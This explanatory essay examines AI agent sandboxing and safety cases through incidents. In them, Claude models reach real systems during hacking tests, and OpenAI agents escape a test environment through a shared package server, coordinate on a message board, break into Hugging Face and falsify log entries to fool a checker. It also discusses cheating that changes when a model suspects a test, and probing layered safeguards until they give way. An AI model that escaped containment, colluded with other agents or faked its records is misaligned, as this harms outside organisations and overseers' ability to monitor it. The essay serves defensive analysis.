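For the remaining decisions, Anthropic built an "auto mode", in which another AI model approves or blocks commands. It blocks about 83 per cent of actions in which Claude goes further than the user intended, and wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of harmless commands. If Claude issued 10,000 commands and 20 of them went too far, auto mode would stop about 17 of the 20 and miss 3, while also blocking about 40 harmless commands. False alarms would outnumber correct blocks by more than two to one, despite the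 low error rate, because harmless commands are so much more common. Anthropic therefore treats auto mode as an extra layer inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for one.

Experienced users seem to supervise Claude differently. They let it act without approval about twice as often as beginners do, but they also interrupt it more often. This may work better than reading every request if the user understands the commands and is watching, but both are unlikely when one person runs many agents at once.

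### Different boundaries for different users

Anthropic chooses the boundary based partly on whether the user could recognise a dangerous action. Office workers often can't tell what a command will delete, though programmers usually can. Claude Cowork, the company's agent for general office work, therefore relies on a stricter boundary that doesn't depend on the user's judgement.

| Product | Where Claude's code runs | What it can reach | Main cost |
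|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, the chat service | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Files in that session, and services the user connects | No lasting workspace, no access to the user's own files |
| Claude Code | A sandbox on the user's computer | Can read files widely but change only the project folder; no network by default | The user must understand commands |
| Claude Cowork | A *virtual machine*, a simulated computer inside the user's own | Folders the user selects | Slower start, and company security software can't see inside |

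Folders in Cowork can be read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. The last option is like the database account without delete rights. Passwords stay outside the virtual machine, so Claude can't leak them from inside it, whether because of an attacker, a user or its own mistake.

Anthropic first tried the strictest design, running all of Claude's agent software inside Cowork's virtual machine. This proved impractical because the whole product stopped working when the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the part that handles planning and conversation with the user outside the machine, and left the part that runs code inside. Anthropic judges that this made little difference to security, because the virtual machine still controls the code's access to files and the network. But the change gave up one advantage of the original design, which was that no component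 outside the machine could grant an exception.

Isolation also makes an agent harder for security teams to monitor. Many companies install software that watches every computer for signs of an attack, but it could not see inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve records afterwards, but they can't watch the agent live. An engine's casing also hides what is inside, so engineers add sensors and inspection ports, but Cowork's equivalent is still incomplete.

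### How data got out of working sandboxes

The software developer Willison (2026) praised Anthropic's article because companies rarely document their sandboxes well enough for outsiders to judge them. Much of the article's value is in the failures it describes.

In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic tested the company's defences by sending an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked like a routine task but included an instruction to send login credentials to an outside address. The employee ran it, and when the researcher repeated the test 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times. Claude's training and the classifiers were unlikely to flag the instruction because it came from the user. Blocking outgoing traffic or access to the credentials would have prevented the leak every time.

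Such a block can also fail because its rule is incomplete. Cowork's network filter allowed traffic to Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher showed that an attacker could use this route to get files out of a user's folder. The filter worked as designed, but it checked only where the data was going, not whose account would receive it. In Leveson's terms, a constraint was missing. Anthropic has since added a check on the account.

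Outsiders also found that Claude Code could run an attacker's code before asking whether the user trusted the folder it came from. Anthropic's engineers conclude that widely used components, such as virtual machines, held up better than the software they wrote around them. This partly supports the comparison with jet engines, since years of attacks and repairs have made standard sandboxing software dependable, much as years of flying did for engines. But each new AI product adds connections that have no such history, and attackers can start looking for faults in them as soon as the product is released.

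### Tests that reached real systems

Several of Anthropic's most serious incidents happened in tests of how well Claude can hack. On 30 July 2026 the company reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Anthropic had reviewed about 141,000 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

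The models could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that ran the tests had left it with a live connection. Anthropic had deliberately turned off the filters against hacking, as it must to measure what a model can do. The environment's configuration was therefore almost the only barrier, and it was wrong. Defence in depth is meant to protect against a mistake of this kind, but Anthropic concedes that it had relied largely on a single layer.

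Finding the incidents was also hard. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first search missed some relevant records, including those of a fourth case, from January. The company then searched about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other cases as severe. Unlike an airline, which knows within seconds that an engine has burst, Anthropic took about seven months to learn of the January incident.

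The instructions had made matters worse by telling Claude that it had no internet access, so it may have mistaken real systems for part of the simulation. Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet", which still applies if someone has left a connection open. It also asks them to check the sandbox before every test and to confirm that the task is solvable, because agents given an impossible task tend to look for other ways to complete it. When a new classifier detects an attempt to leave the test environment, it blocks the action and alerts a person.

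Anthropic blames the models as well as their containment. It thinks the models explained away evidence that the systems were real, and were willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. To study one possible cause, its researchers trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model did not behave as badly before that training, and nor did several of Anthropic's public models. The experiment is good evidence against treating alignment and containment as alternatives, since poor training made the model much more determined to get past its sandbox.

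### Unintended actions on ordinary websites

The next disclosure involved less serious behaviour in more ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions on real websites, ran commands on a server, or submitted a sensitive form that it should not have submitted. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a false tip about a homicide.

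Anthropic rated the practical effects as minimal, but the cases are worrying because they happened during routine tasks, including web searches, data collection and filling in forms. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, explains that when Claude couldn't finish a task as instructed, it mostly carried on past the obstacle. A person hired to collect public data would usually stop at a locked page and ask. Anthropic thinks clearer limits in the instructions might have prevented some of the cases, but it accepts that real users give vague instructions every day.

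The company responded by cutting off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed its security and monitoring measures. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reports this. Cutting off access is elimination in the hierarchy of controls, and it should reliably keep tests from affecting outside websites. But Anthropic loses a direct way to see how Claude behaves on the live web, where customers continue to use it. Copies of websites can fill part of the gap, but only for the sites and obstacles that somebody thought to copy.

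### The sandbox tests of November 2026

A month later Anthropic published results from a sandbox it had deliberately weakened to see whether Claude would exploit the gaps. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives the figures.

| Model | Scenarios in which it used files or credentials from outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
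| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The difference between the two newer models is too small to mean much, but both did far better than Mythos 5. Since the sandbox had gaps, the improvement must come from the models' behaviour, which makes it an improvement in alignment, not containment. It may be smaller than it looks, because Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was in a test than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

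The test doesn't measure how often a real sandbox has such a gap. Suppose one in 100 does, and a model uses the gap in 3.1 per cent of tasks. On average it would get out in about 3 of every 10,000 tasks, compared with 39 for a model that behaved like Mythos 5. But developers often run thousands of tasks in copies of the same sandbox, so escapes would be clustered. 5,000 tasks would produce about 155 escapes if that sandbox has the gap and none if it doesn't. The four incidents in Anthropic's hacking tests were clustered in the same way, since they all happened in environments built by one partner.

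## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. Nobody had told them to attack the company. They did it while looking for a way to cheat on the test.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own investigation, and a longer technical report gives the details. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on the same day, 26 August. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. OpenAI could remove confidential details, and METR marks where an important one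 is missing.

### What the test environment was meant to guarantee

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. Each agent gets a target program and must use one specified flaw to retrieve a *flag*, a piece of data that proves it got in.

A model that refused to attack the target would score zero however skilled it was, so developers reduce refusals for such tests. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had done this and had also turned off the classifiers that normally stop its models from carrying out high-risk hacking. That left containment as the main safeguard, as in Anthropic's hacking tests.

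OpenAI gave each agent its own sandbox with no direct internet access, and the agents were not supposed to communicate with one another. They needed to install software packages, so OpenAI let the sandboxes connect to a shared internal server that stored packages and fetched new ones from the internet. The server had a safety purpose, since it let agents install packages without internet connections of their own.

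But the server needed internet access, and agents could see traces of each other's activity on it. Many sandboxes used the same login. The guarantees that agents had no internet access and no contact with each other therefore both depended on one piece of commercial software that OpenAI hadn't written.

### Ten weeks from the first note to the disclosure

According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble started during training on 8 May, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from web documents it could not open. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent kept trying for a long time. It failed to reach the internet through the package server, but left a file there. Four days later, another agent left a note on the server asking for a file it lacked. Other agents found the note and began writing their own.

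| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note for other agents |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package server; around this time an OpenAI team notices both the notes and the forbidden access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the server |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the test, and they let it continue |
| 4–6 July | The agents' traffic crashes the server; OpenAI discovers the intrusion and rebuilds it |
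| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which shuts them out on the 13th |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who is behind it |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
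| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public |

Agents first reached the internet 54 days before the alert that ended the tests. OpenAI connected the break-in with its own agents nine days after it happened. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

Hugging Face needed about two days to shut the agents out. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company noticed the attack with the help of language models that sort its security alerts.

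The June intrusion into OpenAI's own server was a warning, much like the Pensacola engine failure that preceded Southwest flight 1380. The engine's maker had 20 months between the two failures to find the next cracked blade, while OpenAI had 15 days between the June intrusion and the Hugging Face break-in.

### Isolation, monitoring, patching and response

Isolation failed twice. After the crash, OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about, withdrew the shared login from new work and put a rebuilt server online early on 6 July. Less than two days later, agents reached the internet through a different flaw that nobody had reported. Unlike fan blades, the agents kept looking for another weak spot, because the repair hadn't removed their reason for trying to get out.

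Monitoring could have caught the agents, but OpenAI had not turned it on for these tests. The company used *chain-of-thought monitors*, AI models that read the reasoning an agent writes down as it works, on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the agents wrote bluntly about what they were doing. One wrote of the attack, "This is arguably unauthorized." But OpenAI had improved its monitoring with the incident in mind, so the result is better than it would have been in July. METR didn't check the result, because its investigation didn't cover how well safeguards worked.

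The missing monitors are harder to excuse than the missing filters, because a monitor that only reads the agent's reasoning leaves its score unchanged.

Faster patching would have protected OpenAI but not Hugging Face. The cryptographer Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, faults OpenAI for rebuilding the server without fixing a weeks-old, publicly known flaw in its operating system. Agents did exploit a known flaw of this kind on 19 July, when they took over part of OpenAI's research cluster, but they did not use it to reach Hugging Face.

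The response to early warnings was probably the worst failure, because it left time for the other failures to cause damage. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. When the server crashed a week later, the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

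Even the final response was slow compared with the agents. The alert on 19 July came at 12:03, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 entries in a store of passwords and keys.

### What the break-in cost

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own commands on 41 production workers, which process the datasets users upload. They collected passwords, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data, some of which they put in public datasets. They also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services, and broke into a customer's program running on the cloud platform Modal.

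Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models or the software it distributes. It still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. OpenAI's customers lost no data.

The agents could have done much more harm with the access they had, and their narrow aim and an unexplained shutdown limited the damage at least as much as any safeguard did. By 12 July they had administrator-level access to some of Hugging Face's computing clusters, but they mostly searched for information about the test and, according to METR, lost interest when they found little of use. Early that day, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that an outside process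 ended them.

Other companies' safeguards also hindered Hugging Face while the attack was in progress. The company first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading commercial models. Their filters blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights that it could run on its own computers. Anthropic's hacking filters hinder legitimate security work in the same way.

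### Why the agents attacked

METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in groups. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

Impossible tasks drove much of the activity. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other:

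(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to get the flags without attacking their targets. They did not simply submit the flags, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a checker to reject any obtained by cheating. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this checker worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such checker, so the agents could have got full marks without the break-in.

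OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to rewards in training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned a high reward. This kind of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, as did the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication. OpenAI thinks this communication grew out of training agents to work in teams. Anthropic deliberately produced similar behaviour in an experiment with 80 flawed tasks, which makes OpenAI's explanation more credible.

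### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely and began cutting the research sandboxes off from outside networks. It later removed the package server from that environment. OpenAI ended all use of the research model on 25 July, and four days later staff found and shut down one more version from the same family.

The new design assumes that agents will sometimes break out of a sandbox. High-risk code has to run inside a virtual machine, and separate network controls at the sandbox and around the whole cluster limit what it can reach. Any service that the sandboxes still share has to be isolated, restricted or replaced. OpenAI also regularly uses its own models to attack these boundaries, since an unrelated change can open a gap.

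Chain-of-thought monitors must now cover all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. They let the test run on 27 June because they saw no need to stop it, whereas the new rule would require a reason to continue. The rule is still an administrative control, and OpenAI wants severe cases to eventually trigger an automatic shutdown.

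The company now also rewards models in training for recognising a broken task and stopping, and teaches them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them. It paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on the latest models it meant to release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold.

Despite these measures, Green reports, OpenAI caught another agent going beyond its limits and paused such training again in late September, this time on its latest internal model.

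### Was the environment ever sealed?

LeCun blames incidents like this one on leaky sandboxes. Heidy Khlaaf and many security engineers also say that OpenAI never properly sealed the environment, and the facts mostly support them. The sandboxes could connect to a server that was itself on the internet. As METR understands it, the server's makers had not specifically designed it to keep its users apart. OpenAI also resumed the tests two days after discovering that intruders had taken control of the server.

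OpenAI replies that it had tested the sandbox, and that the agents got out by combining flaws nobody knew about. This is a weak defence for a test of how well a model could break into software. OpenAI should have expected the model to try to break into the software around it too.

An air gap would have been the strictest way to isolate the test. OpenAI owns the models, so it could have run them on a cluster with no connection to outside networks and copied in the packages they needed. The agents would then have had no path to Hugging Face, but they could still have left notes for one another on a shared server and taken over machines inside the cluster.

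An air gap is also much less suitable for training agents that have to learn to use the web, and the cheating began in training. Negligence therefore explains well how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them tried to.

### Would better-aligned agents have stayed inside?

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is among those asking what will contain stronger models if these ones could get out. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe the worry behind this question, though they don't fully share it. The worry is that agents may learn to reason covertly, which would make alignment harder and loss of control more common and more damaging.

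The best evidence for this reading is the agents' own reasoning. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and joined anyway. One held back at first because it had no permission to harm a real company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation. When the attack began, 533 agents were already established on the board, and more than 90 per cent of them took part. A few refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

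OpenAI also repeated the test later with the written instructions and surrounding software that its customers get, and found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This suggests the models were not strongly inclined to escape in every setting. But it is risky to rely on a tendency that varies so much, because a developer cannot test every setting in advance.

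Agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. METR found faked entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it studied, all of them small trials. As far as METR could tell, the agents wanted to fool the automated checker they expected, not people, and they showed no interest in disguising their reasoning. This is why chain-of-thought monitors look so effective in hindsight. A model that kept its plans out of its written reasoning would be much harder to catch, so the monitors' success here is little evidence of how well they would work on the stronger models Hobbhahn has in mind.

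The transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days, so METR's investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. This reliance weakens METR's evidence. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack, and METR found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. METR noticed no lies in the analysis, but says it might not have detected them.

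### Agents that pool their discoveries

Green asks whether sandboxing can be enough when agents influence one another through shared services.

Suppose an agent needs two separate flaws to get out and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding each. An agent working alone has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of finding both. If a company runs 20,000 agents that can't communicate, the chance that at least one gets out is about 2 per cent (20,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.02).

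If the agents can leave each other notes, one can find the first flaw and another the second. About 20 agents will find each flaw, so an escape is practically certain, and every agent that reads the notes can then escape the same way. The two barriers are as independent as before, but they protect less because no agent has to find both flaws itself.

METR saw agents test risky ideas for the group even when a failure would ruin their own task. It thinks that together they achieved things that even a long-running agent could not have managed alone. But they also duplicated each other's work and sometimes ignored requests to pause.

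Engineers can remove such a channel inside a closed test by giving each sandbox its own copy of the package store, which the company deletes afterwards. This takes more storage and maintenance, but agents then have nowhere to leave messages for each other. It works only while the agents stay off the web, because no sandbox can give each agent a private copy of the whole internet. Kapoor and Narayanan mention other OpenAI agents that used an old wiki site to communicate despite restrictions. Sandboxing may be enough for tests like ExploitGym, but agents that browse the web will need some other safeguard against collusion.

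### Known methods and stronger models

Kapoor and Narayanan take a position between the two camps. They think known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but that controlling more capable agents remains an unsolved problem. They also admit they had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions.

They are very likely right about the break-in. An air gap would have prevented it, and a monitor might have too, if someone had acted on the alert. OpenAI did get an alert on 27 June, and its staff correctly worked out where it came from. A better monitor would have made little difference if the staff had then made the same decision.

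There is also good evidence that stronger agents will need more containment. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a finding from August that an ordinary virtual machine is not enough to contain a modern agent with hacking skills. OpenAI's new sandboxes are also based on virtual machines, so containment depends heavily on the network controls around them.

Kapoor and Narayanan take some comfort that agents revealed this behaviour while they were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm. METR's findings fit the claim that the agents were bad at hiding it. The claim that they were far from causing serious harm is less reassuring, because they had the access to do it at Hugging Face and were looking for something else.

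They also expect extra spending on control to achieve more than extra spending on alignment. The incident doesn't clearly support that preference, because control and alignment make each other more effective. In the example with two flaws, suppose better training makes agents a hundred times less likely to look for a way out, so only 200 of the 20,000 try. The chance that at least one of them finds a particular flaw is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent, and the chance that the group finds both is about 3 per cent. An escape that was practically certain becomes unlikely, although the agents can still share notes and the sandbox has the same flaws.

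## Applying a safety case to a general-purpose AI agent

OpenAI says it had tested its sandboxes before agents broke out of them. A safety case requires more than a test result, because the operator has to argue, before using a system, that the remaining risk is acceptable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that safety cases come from safety-critical industries.

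OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published two months after the break-in, calls for structured safety documents before any further reinforcement learning on the most advanced models. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". OpenAI expects rigorous safety cases to be harder to make for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because each level of AI capability brings new complexity.

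In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026), a doctoral student in the University of York's safety assurance community, sets out how the standard method would begin. Long argues that anyone who applies it to a highly capable AI immediately runs into unsolved scientific problems in *agent foundations*, a field that studies what an agent is and how it can reason about a world that it belongs to.

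Suppose a company wants to give each of its 160 staff an AI agent that reads and sends email, writes and runs code, and browses the web. If each person gives the agent 25 tasks a day, 250 days a year, the agents will handle a million tasks a year. If the company would accept at most one serious incident a year, such as a leak of customer records, its safety case has to support a rate of no more than one per million tasks.

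### Where the system ends

The first step is to draw the system boundary. Long puts the parts the designer controls inside it and everything else in the environment. If the boundary is too small, nobody deals with some of the risks, and if it is too large, the designer has to answer for risks they can't control. The company might put the model, the sandbox, the mail accounts and the managers who approve the agent's actions inside the boundary, and leave customers, suppliers and websites outside.

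An agent that can write code and use the web can extend itself past this line, for example by opening a free account on a website and running a program there. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) saw something similar during a hacking test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own test systems.

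People can also carry an agent's actions across the boundary. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so it did not need to break out. If the maintainer had accepted the code, a person outside the boundary would have spread it to everyone who used the software.

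The office agent writes to people all day. A manager who approves its payments counts as a safeguard, but may know only what the agent wrote in its summary of each payment.

It is also unclear how many agents the safety case covers. Autio (2026), in *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty*, asks whether "the agent" at Hugging Face was the model's weights, one running copy, a copy with its memory and tools, or the whole group that shared a message board. What engineers need to fix depends on the answer. If the company makes its safety case for one agent at a time, it will miss anything that 160 agents do by leaving files for each other on a shared drive.

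Older theories of rational agents avoid these questions by assuming a fixed line between the agent and the world. *Embedded agency as a lens on LLM systems* contrasts such agents with ones that are part of the environment they reason about, and expresses doubt that anyone can give strong assurances about a system its designers didn't build for formal verification. The company can still enforce part of the line by blocking all but a few network addresses. This works well for programs, but it can't limit what a colleague does after reading an email from the agent.

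### Almost any task in almost any conditions

The next step is to define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the agent should work. The natural definition, "office work", excludes very little, because the agent may receive a contract in Portuguese, a supplier's bankruptcy notice or a message from a customer who sounds suicidal. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs, identifies this breadth of purpose as the difference between the most advanced AI and conventional tools.

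The company could try to test the agent systematically across its domain. Suppose an analyst describes every task by ten features, such as the language, the sender and the tools it needs, and each feature has five possible values. That gives about 9.8 million combinations (5¹⁰). A thousand copies of the agent, each taking a minute per task, could run them all in about a week. The number of combinations therefore isn't the main obstacle, although somebody would have to judge the answers.

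The analyst is more likely to fail by choosing the wrong ten features. Engine makers know from physics that speed, temperature and load affect a disc. Nobody has a comparable theory of which features affect a language model, so the analyst may leave out the dangerous one, such as whether an email mentions plans to replace the agent.

Long adds that safety arguments usually cover intended use but not attacks. A company can't separate intended use from attacks for an agent that reads email, because anyone, including an attacker, can write to it.

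### Hazards that no list can hold

The STPA checklist suited the hospital's dosing assistant because the assistant had only one command, to give a dose. The office agent also has few commands, but some of them can contain almost anything.

| Command | A limit that ordinary software can enforce | Harm that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Send an email | Only to approved addresses | A colleague acts on a false statement |
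| Run code | Only in a sandbox with no network | A wrong formula ends up in the budget |
| Open a web page | Only on approved sites | A reader's comment there contains hidden instructions |

The checklist is almost useless for the command "run code". The analyst asks when the command would be unsafe, and the answer, "when the program does something unsafe", only restates the question.

Harmless steps can also add up to a harmful result. The agent might read a salary spreadsheet to prepare a manager's budget meeting, write notes for the meeting, and send them to everyone on the invitation. Each step is allowed, but together they reveal everyone's salary to the whole department. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) uses the term "delegated discretion" for an agent's freedom to choose its own course of action. Staff want the agent because of this freedom,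 which also makes its hazards hard to list.

*Safety Cases* (2024), an early proposal for applying the method to advanced AI, divides the analysis into two stages. Developers first ask whether any one subsystem, such as an agent with a monitor, could cause an unacceptable outcome by itself, and then look for dangerous interactions between subsystems. This is a sensible way to organise an analysis, but every step in the salary example might pass when examined separately. Developers would then have to catch the problem in the second stage, where the search for interactions has no natural stopping point.

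### Three safeguards in series

Even with an incomplete list of hazards, the company can try to estimate the risk. Suppose it has three safeguards: the model's training, a second model that monitors its actions, and a sandbox with restricted permissions. Each fails on one dangerous task in 100. To be cautious, the company assumes that every task is dangerous. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with a probability of

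0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

That is one incident in a million tasks, or one a year, and the company meets its target.

But suppose some failures have a common cause. An email that looks like an urgent order from the managing director might persuade the agent, satisfy the monitor and lead an administrator to widen the agent's permissions. Reliability engineers use a *beta factor*, β, for the share of a safeguard's failures that have a common cause. The probability that all three fail is then about

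0.01β + (0.01 × (1 − β))³

The first term covers the shared failures and the second covers the coincidences.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Incidents a year in a million tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 0.1% | 11 |
| 1% | 101 |
| 10% | 1,001 |
| All | 10,000 |

If one failure in ten is shared, the company gets a thousand times as many incidents as it planned for. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would prevent less than one of the 1,001 incidents. Testing the safeguards separately wouldn't reveal the shared weakness, because each one fails once in 100 in every row of the table.

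The calculation also assumes that the agent makes only one attempt per task. A thief opening a lock with three dials of 100 positions each may have to try a million combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right position, 300 tries are enough. Error messages can help an agent in the same way. If it learns which safeguard blocked it, it can try variations until it gets past that one and then start on the next. If each try has a 1 in 100 chance of getting past a safeguard, the agent will need about 300 tries on average to get past three, which a program can make in minutes.

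The company can defend itself by stopping an agent that keeps trying. Suppose each blocked attempt has a 10 per cent chance of alerting someone who shuts the agent down. The chance that the agent gets past one safeguard before that happens is

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 0.092

and the chance that it gets past all three is 0.092³, or about 1 in 1,300. If it goes looking for gaps in only one task in 1,000, the company can expect slightly less than one such incident a year.

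Layers can still work against an agent that looks for gaps in them, provided that it rarely does so and that people act on the alerts. OpenAI's staff had an alert in June and let the test continue. How often an agent looks for gaps depends on the model, and the company or the model's developer would have to measure it in tests.

### When the model suspects a test

Unlike a jet engine, a language model can often distinguish a test from actual use. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

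The suspicion matters because it can change what the model does. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested this in an environment built to tempt models into cheating, by adding a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter filters, cheated in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The reported prompt change was also the one that had looked most revealing in earlier experiments, so other wordings may have weaker effects.

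These figures illustrate how badly a safety case might go wrong. Suppose a model takes forbidden shortcuts in 7 per cent of tasks when it suspects a test and in 34 per cent when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of test runs, the measured rate will be about 8 per cent (0.96 × 7 + 0.04 × 34). If it suspects one in only 10 per cent of real tasks, the true rate will be about 31 per cent. The real gap may be much smaller, because being told about a test is not the same as suspecting one, but an analyst would need to know its size.

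Using tools that read a model's internal activity, Anthropic found that awareness of being tested shaped a real choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company says almost nothing about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, since nobody can correct a test result for a bias of unknown size and direction.

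The direction is uncertain because a model's suspicion that it is being tested can also do harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, simulated the incident with the software maintainer. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. An office agent that made the same mistake might treat a real customer as a character in a test. Mythos 5 also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to count bad behaviour as evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

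Even if a model behaved identically in tests and in use, the company would still not have enough evidence. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* considers a charity whose agent handles donors' records and leaks nothing in 10,000 tests. Those tests show only that the testers saw no leak. The charity would need more evidence to claim that the agent won't leak in use, and still more to claim that it can't. By the 3/*n* rule for engines, 10,000 clean tests are compatible with 300 incidents in the office's million tasks. Joshua Clymer, a researcher quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?*, values safety cases partly because they make researchers confront problems that are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use.

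The company could start with a small trial and watch the agent do real work, where it should be less likely to suspect a test. But watching may be getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

### Deciding that the rest is acceptable

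The last step is to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the company is badly placed to do so. It rents the model, so the evidence about training belongs to the developer. When the developer replaces the model, the company has to redo any part of the argument that depends on the model's behaviour. Some of the harm could also fall on outsiders who never agreed to the risk, as it did at Hugging Face.

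The company developing an agent wants to conclude that the agent is safe. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* warns that asking people to build an argument for safety may encourage motivated reasoning. A separate reviewer assigned to find flaws in the argument would help, if that person had the authority to reject it.

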